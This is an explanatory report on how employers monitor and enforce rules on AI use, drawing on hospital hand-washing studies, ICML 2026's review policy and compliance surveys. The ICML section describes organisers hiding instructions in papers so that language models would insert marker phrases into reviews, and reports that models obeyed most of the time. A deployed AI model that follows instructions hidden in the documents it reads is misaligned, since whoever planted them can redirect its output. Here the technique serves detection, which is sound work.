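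Neither penalties nor feedback can give workers more time. If an analyst has twenty minutes to review a forty-page contract, a harsher penalty won't let her check every date, and may only lead her to tick a box confirming checks she didn't make.

### Three and a half years of monitored hand cleaning

Staats, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring*, studied what happened when 71 hospital units began tracking whether individual caregivers cleaned their hands. More than 5,200 caregivers at 42 hospitals wore badges that registered their use of soap and sanitiser dispensers, producing data on some 20 million occasions for hand cleaning. Using the same company's badges, Dai and colleagues found that compliance falls over a shift, so monitoring evidently doesn't eliminate that decline.

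UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing* reports that average dispenser uses per bed per day rose about 60%, from 28.4 in the 17 days before monitoring to 46 at its launch. Workers without badges did not change their habits. Use kept growing until month 20, then declined, and after three years it was back to the level of the first month.

That level was still far above the starting point. The researchers calculated that the decline would take ten years to erase the gain, though this estimate extends the trend well beyond the data.

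The 71 units started monitoring at different times over three years. Staats, Dai and colleagues (2015), in a conference abstract with the same title, explain that the staggered starts separate the effect of monitoring from general trends and public campaigns. A national hygiene campaign might coincide with the start in a few units, but not in all of them. This is strong evidence that monitoring caused the rise, even though nobody randomised the order. The measure is cruder than a compliance rate, because a ward with more visits to patients will use more soap even if its staff are no more careful.

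Units with higher compliance beforehand gained more from monitoring. If AI rules follow the same pattern, monitoring will help least in the teams that need it most, such as one where everybody pastes customer data into a public chatbot. But the units with higher compliance may have had better managers, who would have made better use of the monitoring data.

Nine units later stopped tracking individuals, though the dispensers kept recording use. Use then fell below its level before monitoring began. UCLA Anderson Review gives an average of 35 before monitoring and 28.4 after it ended. It also gives 28.4 as the figure for all units before monitoring, so the number may be an error in one of the two places. The researchers' own summaries confirm the direction of the change but give no numbers.

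In Washington University in St. Louis' *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance*, Dai offered one explanation for why people would end up less careful than when they started. Caregivers may at first have cleaned their hands because they thought it right, but fear of being caught may then have replaced that motive, which psychologists call crowding out. When the monitoring ended, neither motive would have been left.

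The data can't confirm this explanation. A badge records that somebody used a dispenser but not why, and Dai said the team had no data on the underlying psychology. Caregivers may instead have taken the end of monitoring as a sign that hand cleaning no longer mattered much to their managers. Or the managers who dropped the system may already have been losing interest in hygiene, and compliance might have fallen even with the badges still on. The study can't rule this out because the hospitals did not choose the nine units at random.

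An employer could learn more by ending monitoring in randomly chosen teams and asking staff before and after why they follow the rule. It could also tell half of those teams that the rule still matters just as much. If compliance held up only in that half, a better explanation for the drop elsewhere would be that staff took the end of monitoring as a sign that the rule mattered less, rather than that they had lost their own motives for following it.

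Whatever the cause, the result suggests that an employer that logs every AI prompt for six months and then stops could end up with worse compliance than it began with. Nine hospital units are thin evidence for that prediction, though. Some monitoring systems don't last long enough to show an effect. *Obstacles to the successful introduction of an electronic hand hygiene monitoring system* (Levin, Razon and colleagues, 2019) describes one that a hospital removed from an intensive care unit after it failed.

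### Reviewers who had agreed to a ban

The clearest case of an organisation detecting and punishing violations of an AI rule comes from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where researchers review one another's papers. For 2026 it had two rules. Policy A banned any use of language models in reviewing. Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish the wording of a review, but not to judge the paper.

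Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, explain that a single rule would have alienated many people. Among 74 past reviewers who answered a survey, about 40% strongly preferred Policy A, the ban, and about 30% strongly preferred Policy B. The conference therefore let reviewers state a preference and assigned Policy A only to those who had chosen it or said that either would do, so nobody who strongly preferred Policy B had to work under the ban.

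ICML had also warned reviewers in its policy that it could reject their own papers for a violation, and the organisers had announced that they would use automated tools to detect AI use.

In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026), Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues describe how they detected reviews that came from a language model. They hid an instruction in every paper that a model would read but a person would not see. A model that followed the instruction would include two phrases in its review, drawn at random from a list of 170,000. The chance of drawing any particular pair was below one in ten billion, so a review that contained both phrases almost certainly came from a model. They then had a person check every flagged review, and estimated the chance of wrongly flagging even one review under Policy A at 1 in 10,000.

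They found 795 reviews that broke the ban, written by 506 people. ICML deleted those reviews. It also removed 51 reviewers who had used AI in more than half of their reviews, and deleted the rest of their reviews.

The heaviest penalty, paper rejection, applied only to reviewers who were nominated on a submission. ICML requires each submission to nominate one of its authors as a reviewer, and 398 of the 506 reviewers were nominated this way. ICML rejected the 497 papers that listed them as nominees, about 2% of all submissions.

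The count of 795 is a minimum because the markers could reveal only some kinds of AI use and models did not always follow the hidden instruction. In tests, most models followed it more than 80% of the time. If models followed it exactly 80% of the time, the 795 reviews would imply about 990 with detectable kinds of AI use.

ICML describes the 795 as about 1% of all reviews, a figure that is easy to misread as the violation rate. "All reviews" includes those written under Policy B, whose authors were allowed to use AI for some purposes and whom the check did not concern. The right comparison is

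detected violation rate = 795 ÷ number of reviews written under Policy A

The organisers' account doesn't give the number of reviews that fell under Policy A. The detected rate was about 2% if half of all reviews did, and about 4% if a quarter did.

Dislike of the rule is a weak explanation for these violations, because the people who disliked it most were not bound by it. Reviewers who had said they would accept either policy may still have felt little commitment to the ban. Time pressure may also have contributed, since reviewing is unpaid work with a deadline, but the organisers made no judgement about anyone's intentions. Some reviewers broke the rule even though they had been given a choice, had explicitly agreed to it and had been warned of a penalty. Whether the warnings deterred others is unknown, because there was no comparison group without them.

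The penalty also affected people who had broken no rule. Co-authors lost papers because of what one of them did, and some papers needed new reviewers. If an employer cut a whole team's bonus over one member's chatbot use, colleagues would have a reason to watch each other but also to not report what they saw.

Most employers have no check nearly as accurate as ICML's. The organisers did not rely on general AI-text detectors, and an employer shouldn't discipline anyone based on a detector's result. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human writing, 2,000 honest reports will produce 20 false accusations.

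### What predicts compliance in surveys

Researchers have tested deterrence mostly by asking employees about computer security policies, and the results conflict. *Cyber Security Behaviour In Organisations* (2020) cites a 1990 study in which stating penalties improved security behaviour, and later work that disputes this finding.

In *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2019), Cram, D'Arcy and Proudfoot pooled 95 papers to find out what predicts compliance. They sorted 401 variables into 17 categories, ranked their importance, and concluded that much of the research rests on poorly chosen theory. An earlier version (Cram, Proudfoot and D'Arcy, 2017) covered 25 studies, and the table gives some of its results. Zero means no relationship with compliance, and a negative figure means compliance was lower where the factor was higher.

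| What the employee reports | Strength of the link with compliance, 2017 |
|---|---|
| A favourable attitude to complying | 0.57 |
| Personal norms and ethics | 0.54 |
| Belief that people who matter expect compliance | 0.54 |
| Commitment from top management | 0.47 |
| Chance of detection | 0.41 |
| Chance of punishment | 0.33 |
| Cost of complying | −0.33 |
| Severity of punishment | 0.11 |
| Rewards | 0.05 |

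Employees' views of the rule predicted compliance best, and the severity of punishment barely predicted it. The burden of complying mattered about as much as the chance of punishment, which suggests that an employer could improve compliance as much by making a rule quicker to follow as by enforcing it more often.

Trang and Brendel (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Deterrence Theory in Information Security Policy Compliance Research*, found a larger role for severity than the 2017 analysis did. Across 35 studies, the average correlation with compliance was 0.33 for the certainty of formal penalties and 0.29 for their severity. For speed it was 0.22, based on only four studies. The two analyses probably disagree partly because Trang and Brendel included research on computer misuse that the 2017 analysis left out.

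In their comparison of motives, severity had a correlation of 0.40 in studies of malicious or partly malicious acts, such as unauthorised access, and 0.24 in the rest. The correlations for certainty did not differ significantly between the two groups. Most people who break AI rules are trying to get work done, so the threat of dismissal is likely to deter them less than it would deter someone stealing data.

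*How legal awareness shapes developers' data compliance behavior* cites Trang and Brendel as evidence that certainty has a stronger and steadier effect than severity. The difference between 0.33 and 0.29 is too small to be strong evidence for this, and the confidence intervals overlap. The 2017 figures and the results for non-malicious violations are better evidence.

All of this research has a serious weakness. Of the 25 studies in the 2017 analysis, 21 measured whether employees intended to comply. Five asked whether they actually did, including one that also measured intention, and those five relied on employees' own reports. An analyst can sincerely intend to check every summary and still skip the check just before the end of the workday. The correlations also don't establish cause. Careful employees may assume that their employer is monitoring them, while employees who have broken a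 rule many times without consequence have learned that their employer isn't.

### How employers punish AI violations

If workers' own accounts are right, discipline for AI use is already common. In PagerDuty's survey of large companies, 53% of those who had used AI in ways they believed broke company policy said they received informal feedback or guidance as a result. 48% reported formal consequences, such as a warning or disciplinary action, and 28% reported disapproval from coworkers.

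Practice seems to vary by country. PagerDuty's British report (2026) puts informal feedback at 59% and formal consequences at 39%, while its Australian report (2026) puts them at 58% and 53%. Each pair of figures comes from fewer than 180 people, so only the difference in formal consequences is large enough to take seriously.

The 48% is surprisingly high. Combined with the 66% who had broken a policy, it would mean that nearly a third of everyone who had used AI at work in these companies had faced a formal consequence, though some respondents may have counted an automatic on-screen warning as one. The survey can't show that punishment works, because it doesn't report what each person had done or whether they stopped afterwards. And 81% of all respondents believed that leaders face different AI rules, or different treatment under them, which makes any penalty look less fair.

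Workers who fear how their employer will react have a reason to hide their AI use. When asked why they might conceal it, 33% of AI users chose avoiding scrutiny from managers, and 30% chose restrictive company policies. About 39% of respondents would rather use AI without telling anyone than risk being told they can't, as would 47% of those at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue.

Monitoring may lead workers to move their AI use to personal devices instead of stopping. Half of the respondents to PagerDuty's survey had used AI for work tasks on personal devices, where an employer's software may not record it. The figures don't show that monitoring was the reason, since phones are also convenient. But if chatbot traffic on company laptops falls after a round of warnings, the employer can't tell whether workers have stopped using AI or switched to their phones.

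Some hidden practices are attempts to be careful. *Cyber Security Behaviour In Organisations* describes "shadow security", in which employees who believe they can't follow the official policy invent a substitute that management rarely sees. A clerk who can't get the approved tool to open her file might paste the figures into a public chatbot after changing every name by hand. An employer that punishes her for using the wrong tool loses the chance to learn that the approved one is broken.

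### Amnesty and blame-free reporting

In an amnesty, an employer promises not to punish past violations that people admit by a certain date. Blame-free reporting is a standing promise not to punish people who promptly report a violation or an error. In both cases, the employer gives up some punishment in exchange for information.

The case for them starts from what a worker gains by staying silent. She does better by reporting a violation only if

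R < c × H

where R is what reporting costs her, c is the chance that her employer would find out anyway, and H is the penalty if it does. Suppose a payroll clerk has pasted in the salary sheet, sees a 10% chance of discovery, and would pay £2,000 to avoid the penalty that would follow. Silence has an expected cost of £200. If reporting brings a warning that she would pay £1,000 to avoid, she will keep quiet. If it brings only an awkward conversation, she may report within the hour, while her employer can still ask the supplier to delete the data.

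Monitoring and blame-free reporting can support each other, because workers have more reason to report when discovery is more likely. An employer that offers an amnesty and asks everyone which unapproved tools they have used, and for what, also gets a list of the tasks that its approved tools handle badly.

However, a promise not to punish weakens the deterrent. If the clerk knows that she can paste in the sheet, get her formula and confess without consequence, her expected penalty falls to almost nothing. Colleagues who took the time to remove names will also find the promise unfair, as will those the employer disciplined last month. The employer may also be unable to keep the promise. If a leak has harmed customers, the employer may have to tell them, and they may want to know how it dealt with the person responsible.

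The balance between these arguments depends mainly on whether the employer can limit the damage by learning of a violation early. When it can, for example because a supplier can still delete the data or a client hasn't yet used a report with a wrong date, an unreported violation usually does more harm than a few extra violations. When nothing can be undone, the employer gains less from hearing about the violation, and deterrence deserves more weight.

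A workable promise could cover violations that people report within a day, but not deliberate harm, concealment, or a shortcut repeated after the employer has fixed the problem behind it. Nobody seems to have tested such a scheme on AI rules. Some of the ICML reviewers wrote to the organisers to accept responsibility, but only after the check had caught them, so their messages are little evidence of whether people would come forward unprompted.

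### Measuring compliance with an AI rule

An employer can't tell whether monitoring, training or a new tool has worked unless it measures the compliance rate before and after.

The employer has to decide what counts as one chance to follow the rule. For a checking rule, that might be each AI-assisted summary sent to a client. An analyst complied if every date in the summary has a correct page reference. A vague rule such as "use AI responsibly" can't be monitored this way, because two people reading the same summary couldn't agree on whether the analyst had followed it.

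Compliance with rules about which AI tool to use is harder to measure, because the employer can't see when somebody uses a phone. Hospitals that can't watch every room sometimes measure how much soap they use. ISID's *Guide to Infection Control in the Healthcare Setting* describes this as a stand-in that follows trends across day and night shifts. Employers can measure use of the approved AI tool for the same purpose, but this shows a trend, not a rate, because more use of the approved tool doesn't prove less use of the others. An anonymous survey question, such as "The last time you used AI on a customer's file, which tool was it?", would provide some of the missing information.

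A firm can estimate compliance by checking a random sample of summaries. If it sends out 3,000 in a quarter and a reviewer finds that 150 of 200 chosen at random comply, the estimated rate is 75%, give or take about 6 percentage points. The firm should sample summaries rather than analysts, because the busiest analysts send out most of the summaries. It should also report deadline days separately, since an overall rate of 75% could combine 90% on quiet days with 45% on deadline days.

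**Comparing teams that start at different times.** Compliance may rise after a new measure for other reasons, such as a better AI model or a slow month. Staggering the start, as the hospital units did, can help separate the measure's effect from these causes. The employer first records compliance in every team, then introduces the measure in one team after another, preferably in an order drawn by lot.

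| Team | January–February | March–April | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts in March | 60% | 78% | +18 points |
| Starts in May | 62% | 67% | +5 points |

Both teams improved, so something else probably helped too. The measure's own effect is closer to 13 points than to 18. If the second team makes a similar jump in May, the improvements are unlikely to be a coincidence. The employer should then keep measuring, because compliance in the hospitals was still rising after a year and a half, and a short trial would have missed the later decline.

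**Telling staff what is recorded.** ICML told its reviewers in advance that it would analyse reviewing data. An employer should likewise tell staff what it records, who can see it, how long it keeps it and whether it can lead to discipline. People who know they are being measured may behave better, which inflates the measured compliance rate. Secret measurement avoids that but deters nobody, and staff who discover it will have less reason to report their own mistakes. As a reasonable compromise, the employer can announce the sampling but not which summaries it will cover, and publish results for teams rather than individuals. If each sampled violation led to a warning, analysts would soon learn to produce page references without opening the contract.

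Even an accurate compliance rate can mislead, because a team can perfectly follow a bad rule. *Barking Up the Wrong Tree?*, a critique of research on security policies, points out that the link between compliance and organisational outcomes is unclear, and that policies vary widely in clarity and completeness. The reviewer who samples the 200 summaries should also count the wrong dates in them. If analysts who follow the rule let through as many errors as those who don't, the employer needs a better check rather than stricter enforcement.
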